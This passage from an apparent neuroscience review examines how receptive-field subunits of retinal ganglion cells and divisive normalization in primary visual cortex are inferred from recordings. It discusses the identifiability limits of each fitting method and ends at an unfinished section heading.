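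$$h\big((\mathbf{k}+\boldsymbol{\delta})^{\top}\mathbf{x}\big)+h\big((\mathbf{k}-\boldsymbol{\delta})^{\top}\mathbf{x}\big) \approx 2h(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}) + h''(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})\,(\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\mathbf{x})^2$$

The terms proportional to $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ cancel. Halving the distance between the filters therefore cuts the difference between the pair and a single merged subunit to a quarter, and telling the two models apart takes about 16 times as much data. For the same reason, if two fitted filters coincide, the gradient that would separate them is zero, even if the cell has two distinct subunits. Near that point the loss is almost flat, so a fit can stay there for a long time.

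### Spike-triggered clustering

In *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020) fitted subunits to parasol cells, a common type of ganglion cell in the macaque retina. They assumed each subunit has an exponential nonlinearity, so the firing rate is $g\big(\sum_n w_n\exp(\mathbf{k}_n^{\top}\mathbf{x})\big)$ with non-negative weights $w_n$. They first fitted the filters as if $g$ were linear, then fitted $g$ with the filters' directions fixed.

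With Gaussian white noise, the exponential turns the search for filters into a clustering problem. The probability density of the stimuli is proportional to $e^{-\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2/2}$, and multiplying it by one subunit's output gives

$$e^{-\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2/2}\,e^{\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}} = e^{\lVert\mathbf{k}\rVert^2/2}\,e^{-\lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{k}\rVert^2/2}$$

The stimuli that trigger a spike through this subunit therefore form a round cloud centred on its filter. A cell with several subunits has several overlapping clouds, each centred on one subunit's filter.

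The algorithm starts from random filters and weights. For each stimulus that preceded a spike, it calculates each subunit's share of the predicted drive. It then replaces each filter with the average of these stimuli, weighted by that subunit's shares, and adjusts the subunit weights to match. For example, if the current filters are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ with equal weights, the stimulus $(3,1)$ gives outputs of $e^6$ and $e^2$, so the first subunit's share is 98%. With a single subunit, the result is the spike-triggered average.

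No round raises the approximate loss, so the procedure always converges, but possibly to a local optimum. Suppose three clouds lie far apart and two of the three fitted filters start near the same cloud. These two share that cloud, while the third settles between the other two clouds. To correct this, a filter would have to cross a region with few spike-triggered stimuli, which would make the fit worse before it got better.

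The rate at which the fit leaves the flat region around merged filters is also easy to calculate. When two equally weighted filters nearly coincide, each round multiplies the gap between them by the variance of the spike-triggered stimuli in the direction of the gap. If the true filters are $\mathbf{k}\pm\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and equally active, that variance is $1+\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2$ along $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The gap grows by 25% per round for $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert=0.5$ but by only 1% for $\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert=0.1$, which an analyst could mistake for convergence.

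Sampling noise makes this worse. With 400 pixels and 4,000 spikes, noise alone raises the variance in some irrelevant direction to as much as 1.73. This exceeds the true variance of 1.25 along the right direction, so the filters separate along the wrong one. By the threshold for spike-triggered covariance, the right direction begins to emerge only at 6,400 spikes. When Shah and colleagues used fine pixels, one of the five fitted subunits matched the whole receptive field (the region of the image that affects the cell) and the other four were mostly noise, even with 97 minutes of data. Sampling noise probably explains this result too.

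Ignoring the output curve in the first stage carries another risk. If a cell with two exponential subunits squares their sum, then

$$(e^{u}+e^{v})^2 = e^{2u}+2e^{u+v}+e^{2v}$$

A model with a linear output needs three subunits to give the same response. One of them has a filter that is the sum of the two true filters, and it matches no part of the cell. Shah and colleagues justify assuming a linear output by noting that the fitted output curves were approximately linear.

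The likelihood of held-out data determined the number of subunits. For OFF parasol cells with 24 minutes of white noise, the best number was usually between four and six. Adding a subunit typically split an existing one in two and left the others nearly unchanged, until the new subunits became noisy and overlapped heavily.

The best number of subunits is smaller than the number of bipolar cells. In a simulated ganglion cell, 64 cones fed 12 bipolar cells, and the stimulus pixels were as coarse as those in the recordings. The method found fewer than 12 subunits, each of which combined several neighbouring bipolar cells. Shah and colleagues report accurate recovery with enough data, but their simulation at the resolution of single cones used six hours of stimuli.

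For short recordings or fine pixels, they added a penalty that favours compact filters. Each pixel's penalty is its absolute weight divided by the sum of 0.01 and its neighbours' absolute weights. An isolated pixel with weight 0.1 has a penalty of 10, while the same pixel beside a neighbour of weight 1 has a penalty of about 0.1. An ordinary sparsity penalty would be the same for both.

### Spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization

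Liu, Schreyer and colleagues (2017), in *Inference of neuronal functional circuitry with spike-triggered non-negative matrix factorization*, took a different approach, which needs no formula for the response. They averaged the stimulus frames before each spike over time, weighting them by the time course of the spike-triggered average. This leaves one image per spike. They stacked the images as the rows of a matrix $S$ and approximated it by a product:

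$$S \approx WM, \qquad M \geq 0$$

Each row of $M$ is a *module*, a candidate subunit filter with no negative pixels. The matrix $W$, which can have negative entries, records how much of each module goes into each image.

The fit starts from random modules and alternates between solving for $W$ and solving for $M$. To escape local optima, Liu and colleagues periodically delete, duplicate or split modules at random, or add noise. If two modules share one subunit while a third covers two, deleting one of the duplicates and splitting the third module corrects an error that small steps cannot.

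They always fitted 20 modules rather than searching for the best number. They counted a module as a subunit if its pixels formed a compact patch or if the firing rate depended strongly on its output. They discarded the remaining modules, which looked like noise and had little relation to the spikes.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cell with five subunits, each covering $4\times4$ pixels. Four formed a square, and the fifth overlapped all of them. The subunits squared their outputs above a threshold. The method recovered all five subunits from 3,500 spikes, and accuracy levelled off at about 1,500 spikes. Accuracy fell steeply only after they replaced about half of the spikes with spikes at random times.

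In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, the factorization did worse than clustering. It often returned mixtures of the true subunits, and its results varied more between random starts. But the comparison favoured clustering because the simulated subunits had the exponential nonlinearity that clustering assumes. They also ran the factorization without its penalties and without repeatedly perturbing the modules, as Liu and colleagues recommend doing.

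### Direct fitting with penalties

Maheswaranathan and colleagues fitted every part of a cascade by maximum likelihood, including the shapes of the subunit nonlinearities. They built each nonlinearity from about 30 smooth bumps, so it could be a threshold, a parabola or almost any other smooth curve. The final output curve was a soft rectifier with an adjustable gain and threshold.

Gradient descent on the filters, the subunit nonlinearities and the output curve together tended to get stuck at less accurate solutions, so they were optimized in turn, each with the other two held fixed. This procedure gave similar results from different random starts.

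The model's filters span space and time and are constrained by two penalties. One favours filters with few nonzero weights. The other, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of the filter's position-by-time matrix, and it favours filters in which every position has nearly the same time course. Both penalties have sharp corners where the gradient doesn't exist, so *proximal algorithms* handle each one in a separate step that has an exact solution. For the sparsity penalty, this step moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero.

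Models with four to six subunits again predicted held-out data best, and surplus subunits ended up with flat nonlinearities. Across 23 salamander cells, the cascade predicted spikes 53% better than LN models. The agreement with the macaque count means little, because both counts depend on the stimulus. The salamander experiment used long bars, so bipolar cells along the same bar received the same light and could act only as a single subunit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues estimate that a ganglion cell has 10 to 50 bipolar inputs, and 25 inputs in a square array would appear as about five subunits.

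The paper's main text reports no recovery test on simulated cells. It cites McFarland and colleagues, who recovered two simulated subunits with a similar model but lower-dimensional stimuli.

The fitted nonlinearities may explain why so much data is needed. On average, a subunit reached 40% of its maximum output only when its input was 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, which happens on about one frame in a thousand. In 40 minutes at 100 frames a second, each subunit would therefore reach this level on only about 240 frames.

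Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied the same two penalties to simpler statistics of the recordings. With the penalties, a spike-triggered average from about 5 minutes of data predicted as well as an unpenalized one from 40 minutes. Spike-triggered covariance needed about 10 minutes with the penalties to find the space spanned by the filters as accurately as it did from 40 minutes without them. They measured this accuracy against the space found by their own cascade fits, which used the same penalties, so the comparison may overstate how much data the penalties save.

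### Subunits made of single cones

Freeman and colleagues used a stimulus fine enough to drive individual cones. In 15 macaque retinas, they recorded from OFF midget cells, which have the smallest receptive fields in the primate retina. After locating the cones, they converted each stimulus frame into a list of cone inputs, typically 5 to 15 per ganglion cell. To fit the subunits, they then had to decide which cones shared a subunit.

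Each cone had to belong to exactly one subunit, to ensure a unique solution, but ten cones can still be grouped in 115,975 ways. The search therefore began with one cone per subunit, tried every merger of two subunits, kept the one that most improved the likelihood, and repeated until no merger increased the likelihood. For ten cones, this takes at most 165 trial mergers. The procedure never undoes a merger, so it cannot correct an early mistake.

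In simulations based on a real cell's fitted parameters, 8 or 16 minutes of data were nearly always enough to recover the correct grouping of cones into subunits, and typical recordings lasted 30 minutes. However, the simulated cell fit the rule that subunits do not share cones, so the test does not show what happens when a real cell's subunits do share them.

About 48% of the cells had only single-cone subunits. Another 27% had some subunits with two cones, and 13% had some with three. The model explained 18% more of the variance in held-out responses than an LN model. On the 20% of frames where the two models disagreed most, the gain was 92%.

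Most of this gain came from rectification rather than from grouping the cones. The full model predicted only 0–10% better than a model that gave each cone its own rectifying subunit. Held-out prediction on white noise was therefore weak evidence for the particular groups, and a more specific test was needed.

### Evidence that a subunit is real

Freeman and colleagues ran such a test during the recording. They fitted the model while the retina was still alive, then chose pairs of cones that it placed in the same subunit or in different ones. The effects of darkening one cone and brightening the other should cancel within a subunit but not between subunits. Across 252 pairs, the full model explained 24% of the variance in the responses, compared with 11% for a model with single-cone subunits and 10% for the LN model. This supports the grouping, although most of the variance remained unexplained.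 With some exceptions, the subunits were also larger farther from the centre of the retina, as anatomical counts of cones per bipolar cell predict.

Shah and colleagues designed stimuli that would silence an LN cell. If $\mathbf{k}$ is the cell's overall filter, they removed the part of each white-noise frame that lies along it:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{k}}\,\mathbf{k}$$

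For a cell with two rectifying subunits, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the overall filter is $(1,1)$. Removing the component along this filter turns the frame $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, which gives an LN model zero drive, but the first subunit still outputs 1. Real OFF parasol cells responded vigorously and repeatably to stimuli modified in this way. In three retinas, the average correlation between predicted and recorded firing rates was 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03 for a model with one subunit, and it rose with the number of subunits up to about four to six.

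These responses rule out the LN model, but many other arrangements of subunits would respond too. Comparing the fitted subunits with the same number of subunits in deliberately wrong positions would test the fitted arrangement.

Natural images are much less useful than white noise for finding subunits. When Shah and colleagues estimated subunits directly from natural images, every subunit looked like the whole receptive field. Neighbouring pixels in these images tend to brighten and darken together, so neighbouring bipolar cells receive nearly the same input and behave like one large subunit. Shah and colleagues therefore kept the filters estimated from white noise and refitted only their strengths and the output curve to the natural images.

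Neighbouring ganglion cells share bipolar cells, which allows another check. For a group of four cells, a common set of 12 subunits predicted the responses about as well as 15 subunits fitted cell by cell. In the common set, single shared subunits replaced pairs of overlapping subunits from the separate fits, as expected if each pair represented the same bipolar input.

Recordings from bipolar cells are the most direct evidence on whether subunits correspond to bipolar cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their subunits with eight bipolar cells and found that the receptive field centres were similar in size. This makes the subunits plausible as a group but does not match any of them to a particular cell. Liu and colleagues recorded from a bipolar cell and many ganglion cells at the same time. For 9 of 17 bipolar cells, a subunit of at least one ganglion cell overlapped the bipolar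 cell's receptive field by more than half. The other eight had no match, possibly because they did not connect to the recorded ganglion cells or because the method missed them.

*Neural System Identification with Spike-triggered Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2018) extended this comparison to activity by assigning each spike of a ganglion cell to one subunit. In its example, the spikes assigned to the subunit that overlapped the recorded bipolar cell had a correlation of 0.14 with that cell's voltage, compared with about 0.02 for the other subunits. But a subunit and a bipolar cell at the same place respond to the same light, which could correlate them even if the bipolar cell were not connected to the ganglion cell.

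As a control, Jia and colleagues showed that overlapping subunits of an ON and an OFF cell were uncorrelated. This result does not exclude the alternative, because one of those subunits responds to brightening and the other to darkening. Injecting current into the bipolar cell and checking whether the ganglion cell fires would test the connection without relying on shared light.

### Subunits produced by the penalty

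The centre of a ganglion cell's receptive field is compact and mostly of one sign. A method that must divide it into non-negative or compact pieces might return a neat mosaic whatever the underlying circuit. Shah and colleagues raise two related criticisms of the factorization method. Its non-negative filters cannot represent the opposite-sign surrounds of real bipolar cells. Its sparsity penalty can also change the size of the subunits, and size is part of the evidence that they match bipolar cells.

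In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the method recovered the five subunits equally well when each one squared its output without a threshold. The spikes alone could not have identified the true set because of the rotation ambiguity, so the non-negativity constraint must have helped to select it. For example, rotating the filters $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ by 45 degrees produces the filter $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, which the constraint excludes because it has a negative weight.

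In that simulation the true filters were non-negative, so the non-negativity constraint led to the right answer. But the constraint can leave more than one candidate. For example, the overlapping pair $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ satisfies it, and so does the equivalent pair that a sparsity penalty prefers.

An incorrect constraint can make a model recover the wrong subunits. When Freeman and colleagues applied their model to parasol cells, the subunits were smaller than anatomy suggests. Parasol cells receive input from more than one type of bipolar cell, and the receptive fields of the different types probably overlap. A model in which subunits can't share cones would have to split overlapping subunits into smaller pieces.

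Jia and colleagues tested whether the modules merely reflect the stimuli. They simulated a cell with four equal subunits and then changed the subunits while keeping the same white noise. One version had three subunits, one twice as large as the others, and another had three overlapping subunits. The spike-triggered average looked similar in each case, but the modules changed to match the new subunits. The method also recovered differences in the subunits' weights and timing.

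These tests show that the modules do not depend only on the stimuli or the outline of the receptive field. But every simulated subunit was compact and non-negative, as the method favours. Simulating an LN cell with one large filter would show whether the method finds subunits where there are none, and simulating subunits with negative surrounds would show how the non-negativity constraint distorts them.

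Shah and colleagues offer a stronger reply to the part of the objection about locality, because their main fits used no penalty. The subunits were still compact, although some of this compactness could have come from the receptive field, since the subunits' weighted sum equals the spike-triggered average. To control for this, they shuffled each pixel's weights among the subunits of the same cell, and the real subunits were much more compact than the shuffled ones. When they did add a penalty, fits to 3 minutes of data placed the subunits in the same locations as unpenalized fits to 24 minutes.

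The stricter assumption that all subunits are shifted copies of one filter improved predictions when data were scarce but worsened them with longer recordings. The subunits of a real cell therefore seem to differ in shape, and enough data can reveal these differences. The unpenalized method did not divide every receptive field into many subunits. One or two subunits gave the best held-out predictions for 48% of ON parasol cells, compared with 3% of OFF parasol cells.

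## Divisive normalization in primary visual cortex

A neuron in primary visual cortex (V1) fires more as the contrast of a grating rises, but the increase slows at high contrast. Its response often falls when an experimenter overlays a second grating at right angles to the first, even if the second grating alone has no effect on the cell. Divisive normalization explains both effects, because extra contrast and extra gratings increase the pooled activity that divides the response. But the usual experiments leave many parameters of the normalization formula undetermined, and circuits without explicit division can produce the same steady-state responses.

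### The contrast-response curve

For a single grating of contrast $c$, which ranges from 0 to 1, the normalization formula reduces to

$$r(c) = \frac{R\,c^{n}}{s^{n}+c^{n}}$$

Here $R$ is the maximum that the response approaches, $s$ is the contrast at which the response is $R/2$, and $n$ sets the steepness. At contrasts far below $s$, the $c^n$ in the denominator is negligible, so $r \approx (R/s^{n})\,c^{n}$. Responses to low contrasts can therefore determine $n$ and the ratio $R/s^n$ but not $R$ and $s$ separately, just as responses to weak stimuli could not separate the two weights of the small network.

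When $n=2$, a cell with $R=100$ and $s=0.5$ has the same ratio $R/s^2=400$ as a cell with $R=400$ and $s=1$. At $c=0.05$ they respond with 0.990 and 0.998 spikes, and with Poisson noise that difference would equal one standard error only after about 18,000 repeats. At $c=1$ they respond with 80 and 200 spikes, so one presentation is enough to tell them apart.

Conversely, data from high contrasts alone determine $R$ but barely constrain the half-saturation contrast $s$. With $R=100$ and $n=2$, $s=0.02$ and $s=0.04$ predict 99.8 and 99.4 spikes at $c=0.5$.

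For some cells no choice of contrasts is enough, because contrast cannot exceed 1. If $R=40$ and $s=2$, the cell fires 8 spikes at full contrast, and if $R=90$ and $s=3$, it fires 9, so the fitted maximum $R$ is an extrapolation in both cases. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* reproduces recordings from cat V1 in which some cells show no saturation.

### Which units are in the pool

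Burg, Cadena and colleagues (2021), in *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, write the general formula as

$$z_l = \frac{y_l^{\,n_l}}{\sigma_l^{\,n_l}+\sum_k p_{kl}\,y_k^{\,n_k}}$$

Here $y_l$ is the rectified output of filter $l$, and $p_{kl}$ is the weight of filter $k$ in the pool that divides it. If a free gain multiplies the ratio, doubling the gain, $\sigma_l^{n_l}$ and every $p_{kl}$ together changes no response, so the absolute size of a pool weight has no meaning until the analyst fixes the scale by convention.

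A contrast series says little about the individual weights. If all the filters share one exponent $n$, scaling an image by $c$ multiplies the pooled sum by $c^n$. The response then has the single-curve form above, with

$$R = \frac{y_{l}^{\,n}}{P}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_l}{P^{1/n}}, \qquad P=\sum_k p_{kl}\,y_k^{\,n}$$

where the outputs $y$ are those at $c=1$. The series depends on the pool only through the total $P$. If two pool members both have output 1 for the image, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give exactly the same curve as weights of 1 and 0. An image that drives only one of them would separate the two possibilities.

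Natural images that drive one filter usually drive similar filters too. Suppose the exponentiated outputs of two pool members have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95 across the images. Their sum then varies 39 times as much as their difference, so estimating the difference between their weights takes roughly 39 times as much data as estimating the sum of their weights to the same precision. A ridge penalty would pull the two weights towards equal values until there were enough data to overcome it.

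Filters in the numerator and denominator can also cancel. Let $u$ and $v$ be the outputs of two filters, and suppose the cell's response is $1/(1+u)$. For any $a$ that keeps $1+av$ positive,

$$\frac{1}{1+u} = \frac{1+av}{1+u+av+auv}$$

A model that allows quadratic terms in the denominator can therefore include a filter $v$ as both excitatory and suppressive, even though the cell's response does not depend on $v$. Burg and colleagues' formula excludes this example because its numerator is a power of a single filter's output.

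### Fitting a ratio

Division also makes the loss nonconvex. Suppose a response is $1/(1+pq)$, where $q$ is the pool's activity and $p$ is its unknown weight. An experimenter measures a response of 0.5 when $q=100$ and 0.6 when $q=0.01$. No single $p$ fits both, as often happens when the data are noisy or the model is wrong. The squared error has one minimum near $p=0.01$, where it is 0.16, and a worse one near $p=67$, where it is 0.25. At the worse minimum, the predicted response for $q=100$ is so close to zero that small changes in $p$ hardly affect it.

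Multiplying out the denominator removes the local minimum. The equation $r=1/(1+pq)$ becomes $pqr = 1-r$, which is linear in $p$, and least squares then gives $p\approx0.01$ from any starting point. Lazar, Ukani and Zhou (2021), in *Sparse Identification of Contrast Gain Control in the Fruit Fly Photoreceptor*, use the same step for a model whose numerator and denominator both contain linear and quadratic filters. They fix the scale by requiring the constants in the denominator to sum to 1. They then solve a convex problem that favours quadratic filters of low rank, as in their earlier work on complex cells. On a simulated photoreceptor, the method recovered all the filters accurately from fewer than 500 measurements, while solving the linear equations directly would have required 1,387.

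With this approach, the measured response multiplies the unknown weight, so noise in the response biases the estimate. If the true values are $p=1$ and $q=1$ and the response has mean 0.5 and variance 0.05, the linear version's estimate of $p$ converges to 0.67 with unlimited data. The bias could be large for the spike counts of a cortical neuron, which are much noisier than photoreceptor currents.

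### A pool learned from natural images

Burg and colleagues fitted the ratio directly to recordings from 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The recordings came from 17 sessions with silicon probes that sampled all the cortical layers. The monkeys fixated a point while 7,250 greyscale images flashed over the cells' receptive fields. A fifth of the images were photographs, and the rest were textures synthesized from those photographs. Each image appeared two to four times, for 60 ms each time, with no gap before the next image. Each neuron's response to a presentation was its spike count from 40 to 100 ms after the image appeared.

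The model applies 32 filters of 13 by 13 pixels, shared by all the neurons, at every position in the image. It rectifies each filter's output, raises it to a learned exponent, and divides it by a learned constant plus a weighted sum of all 32 filters' exponentiated outputs, averaged over a small patch around the same position. The averaging makes this sum less sensitive to the exact position of an edge. Each neuron's predicted response is a weighted sum of the normalized outputs, passed through an output curve.

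The pool weights cannot be negative, so the pool can only suppress. The weights that combine the normalized outputs cannot be negative either, which prevents the model from producing suppression by subtracting one output from another at that stage. Penalties favour smooth filters, few nonzero combining weights and a smooth output curve. There is no penalty on the pool weights, so if the data do not determine how weight is split between two correlated filters, the split depends on the starting values and the fitting algorithm.

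Burg and colleagues ran 1,000 fits with random starting values and penalty strengths, then analysed the ten that best predicted a validation set. They scored each model on separate test images by the share of explainable variance it captured. Explainable variance excludes variation between repeats of the same image, and it made up only 28.5% of the total variance in the average neuron.

| Model | Share of explainable variance captured |
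|---|---|
| One-filter LN model | 16.3% |
| Subunit model without normalization | 46.6% |
| Normalization with equal pool weights | 48.9% |
| Normalization with learned pool weights | 49.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 52.3% |

The score for the LN model comes from an earlier study of the same recordings. The subunit model is the normalization model without the division, so adding division raises the score from 46.6% to 49.6%. This is about half the gap between the subunit model and the convolutional network, a black-box model that learns its later layers without assuming any particular operation.

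Filters in the learned pool contributed more when their preferred orientation was close to that of the filter being divided. Burg and colleagues measured each filter's contribution by multiplying its weight by its average exponentiated output. Filters within 45 degrees of the divided filter's preferred orientation contributed 1.5 times as much as the other oriented filters, and filters within 10 degrees contributed 2.3 times as much as those nearly at right angles. The exponents averaged 1.61.

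### How far the fits support the pool structure

All ten fits showed the preference for similar orientations, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 1.6 for the 1.5-fold ratio. Correlations within the pool affect this result less than they would affect an estimate of any single weight, because shifting weight between two filters with nearly the same orientation hardly changes the total for similar orientations. Agreement among the fits is still weaker evidence than the same result from an independent data set would be, since all ten used the same images, neurons and model class.

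A more specific worry is that each filter belongs to its own pool. Consider a filter that divides only itself:

$$z = \frac{y^{n}}{\sigma^{n}+p\,y^{n}}$$

With only the self-term in the pool, normalization gives each filter a saturating output curve and involves no other unit. Near the point where $py^n=\sigma^n$, a 1% rise in $y$ raises the response by $n/2$%, so a filter with exponent 2 responds there like a filter with exponent 1 and no division. If the similar orientations include the self-term, part of the 1.5-fold ratio may reflect saturation of individual filters.

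The comparison with equal pool weights does not rule out saturation alone, because it forces the self-weight to equal all the others. A model with a free self-weight and one common weight for the other 31 filters would be a better control. If it also reached 49.6%, the data would not be evidence for orientation-specific interactions between filters. The finer comparison is some evidence against saturation alone, which would affect only the smallest differences in orientation, because influence declined gradually as the difference grew.

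Earlier experiments with gratings mostly found suppression that did not depend on orientation, although some cells were suppressed most by masks close to their preferred orientation. Gratings are a poor test of orientation dependence because a mask near the preferred orientation also excites the cell, which can hide the suppression. Burg and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they used natural images, or because they used monkeys while most earlier studies used cats.

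The fits barely test normalization from outside the receptive field, because the images faded to grey beyond the central degree of the visual field and the analysis window ended before much suppression from the surround would have arrived. When Burg and colleagues let the normalization pool extend further, predictions got worse. Larger images shown for longer could still reveal a surround pool.

### Similar accuracy, different computations

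The subunit and normalization models differ by 3 percentage points in average test score, but they behave very differently when gratings overlap. Burg and colleagues found each model neuron's preferred grating patch, added the same patch at right angles, and averaged the response over the positions of the second patch's stripes. The added patch reduced the response by at least 10% in half of the normalization model's neurons, but in almost none of the subunit model's. The test images rarely bring out this difference, so it has little effect on the average score.

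The convolutional network predicted best, but it showed suppression between orientations in fewer neurons than the normalization model did. Its extra accuracy must therefore come partly from something other than stronger suppression. Burg and colleagues suggest that the network's deeper layers approximate division, in which case part of the network would compute the same function as the normalization model. The prediction scores cannot confirm this, because two models that each capture half of the explainable variance may capture different parts of it.

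The overlap test was also run on the fitted models, not on the monkeys' neurons. Showing the same patches to those neurons would reveal which model's predictions are right, and would do so more efficiently than showing them more natural images.

### Circuits that settle at the same response

Even a perfect normalization formula would not show that a neuron divides. Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, analyse a circuit called ORGaNICs (oscillatory recurrent gated neural integrator circuits), in which inhibitory neurons weaken the excitation that other neurons feed back to themselves. With one neuron of each type and the input gains set to 1, the equations are

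$$\tau_y\,\dot y = -\sqrt{a}\;y + z, \qquad \tau_a\,\dot a = -a + \sigma^2 + w\,a\,y^2$$

Here $z$ is the input drive, $y$ is the excitatory neuron's membrane potential, $a$ is the inhibitory neuron's, and the dots denote rates of change. When activity settles, both rates are zero. The first equation then gives $y=z/\sqrt a$, so $ay^2=z^2$, and the second becomes $a=\sigma^2+wz^2$. For positive $z$, the excitatory neuron's firing rate in this model is

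$$y^2 = \frac{z^2}{\sigma^2+w\,z^2}$$

which is the normalization formula with $n=2$. The match is exact in larger circuits if each excitatory neuron feeds back only to itself with weight 1 and the input gains are equal. The time constants $\tau_y$ and $\tau_a$ have dropped out, so no measurement of settled responses can determine them.

Subtraction can also reproduce the normalization formula exactly for one neuron. *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization* describes a neuron that receives a drive $x$, subtracts a feedback term $H(r)$ that depends on its own response, and settles where $r = x - H(r)$. For the target $r=3x^2/(4+x^2)$, a drive of 2 must give a response of 1.5, so the feedback must subtract 0.5. A drive of 10 must give 2.88, so the feedback must subtract 7.12. The feedback term that produces the whole curve rises without limit as the response nears 3.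 For several neurons, the paper finds no simple formula for the equivalent feedback.

For whole populations, Malo, Esteve-Taboada and Bertalmío (2019), in *Divisive Normalization from Wilson-Cowan Dynamics*, relate the division formula to the Wilson-Cowan equations, a classic model of interacting neurons in which inhibition subtracts. If $\mathbf{e}$ is the vector of input energies and $\mathbf{r}$ the vector of responses, their version is

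$$\dot{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{e} - \boldsymbol\alpha\odot\mathbf{r} - W f(\mathbf{r})$$

where $\boldsymbol\alpha$ sets each neuron's own decay, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, $W$ contains the connections and $f$ is a saturating curve. Malo and colleagues solved both models for the input that produces a given response, simplified the two expressions, and matched them term by term. On 35 natural images, the Wilson-Cowan responses settled close to the normalization responses, with a squared difference of about 0.1% of the squared response.

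With fixed connections, the two models match only if the pool weights change with the image, a condition that could be tested. In the equation relating the models, the pool weights onto a neuron are proportional to its connections divided by its own response, and they also depend on the slope of $f$ at the other neurons' responses. If the cortex followed these equations, an analyst who fitted a fixed pool separately to low-contrast and high-contrast images would get different weights, and might mistake the difference for adaptation.

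### Division or subtraction

Subtractive inhibition can pass for division when the stimuli cover a narrow range. Suppose a cell responds to a test grating of contrast $t$ and a mask of contrast $m$ according to

$$r = \frac{100\,t^2}{0.25+t^2+m^2}$$

A rival model subtracts $66.7\,m^2$ from the unmasked response, with a floor of zero. At $t=0.5$, the two models' predictions differ by less than 2 spikes for every mask contrast from 0 to 0.5. Varying only the mask contrast would therefore do little to distinguish the models, but varying the test contrast as well separates them, as the predictions for a mask contrast of 0.5 show.

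| Test contrast | No mask | Mask, division | Mask, subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 80 | 66.7 | 63.3 |

The mask halves the response to the weak grating in the division model and reduces it to zero in the subtraction model. In the division model, the mask also shifts the contrast-response curve to the right, raising the half-saturation contrast from 0.5 to 0.71 without changing the maximum of 100.

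An output threshold makes subtraction look even more like division. Real thresholds are smooth, and below a smooth threshold the output curve is nearly exponential, so subtracting from the drive acts like lowering the gain, as in the centre-surround network. With the curve $\ln(1+e^{u})$, lowering the drive $u$ by 0.69 cuts the response by 49% at $u=-3$ and by 48% at $u=-2$, but by only 14% at $u=5$, well above the threshold. Recording spikes from a weakly driven cell would not be enough to distinguish this subtraction from division by 2, but recording the membrane potential would be, because it would drop by the same 0.69 at every drive.

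The time course of the response is another source of evidence. In the ORGaNICs circuit, the inhibitory neuron is at its resting level when the stimulus appears, and its activity rises only after the excitatory neurons begin to respond. A mask should therefore have no effect at the start of the response and more effect later. A feedforward circuit that computed the pool directly from the input could suppress the response from the start. The approach to the steady state should also depend on contrast. With $\sigma=0.5$, $w=1$ and equal time constants, the equations of Rawat and colleagues predict a damped oscillation at full contrast and a smooth approach at 5% contrast. Burg and colleagues' data contain a single count for each 60 ms presentation, so they cannot show either effect.

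Perturbing the inhibitory neurons would test the mechanism most directly. Holding $a$ in the ORGaNICs circuit at half its normal level would double the settled firing rate at every contrast. Holding the subtractive feedback in the single-neuron model at half its normal level would raise the response by 17% at a drive of 2 and by 123% at a drive of 10. If inhibition were silenced completely, the subtractive neuron would respond in proportion to its drive, while the ORGaNICs neuron's activity would keep rising for as long as the stimulus lasted.

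Burg and colleagues cite perturbation experiments in mouse V1 in which suppression was stronger between neurons with similar preferred orientations. This agrees with their learned normalization pool, although mice and macaques may differ. The experiments provide evidence about which neurons suppress one another, but do not determine whether the suppression is divisive or subtractive.

### Twelve parameters from five stimulus sizes

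Fitting a circuit model instead of the division formula does not avoid these problems, because a circuit has more parameters. The *stabilized supralinear network* is a recurrent model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons that approximates normalization in some parameter ranges. Its settled firing rates satisfy

$$\mathbf{r} = k\,\lfloor W\mathbf{r}+\mathbf{I}\rfloor^{n}$$

where $\mathbf{I}$ is the input from the stimulus, $W$ contains the connections, and $k$ scales the output. Arakaki, Barello and Ahmadian (2017), in *Capturing the diversity of biological tuning curves using generative adversarial networks*, fitted this network to size-tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as a stimulus grows. The connections were random, and the fit estimated the 12 parameters that describe their strength, variability and spatial reach.

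The data were 1,000 simulated curves from a network with known parameters, each measured at five stimulus sizes and one intensity. The fitting procedure trained a second network to distinguish these curves from fitted ones, and adjusted the 12 parameters until that network could not easily separate them. The parameters started at 0.37 times their true values, and the final fit matched the simulated neurons' distributions of peak rate, preferred size, peak width and suppression by large stimuli.

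The paper reports how well these distributions match, but not whether the fit recovered the true values of the 12 parameters. The average curve provides only five numbers. The variation between neurons provides more, including 15 variances and covariances, but these are partly redundant because responses to similar sizes tend to vary together. Arakaki and colleagues warn that very different parameters can produce nearly identical distributions of curves, and they recommend measuring responses to combinations of size and intensity.

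Even then, the responses would not determine the scale of the parameters, because doubling the input and every connection while dividing $k$ by $2^{n}$ leaves all the settled responses unchanged at every stimulus size and intensity. Arakaki and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by fixing $k$ and the input strength at their true values, which an experimenter recording from V1 would not know. Measuring the relation between a neuron's input and its firing rate directly, for example by injecting current, would provide the missing scale.

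## Two explanations of the retina's response to a missing flash

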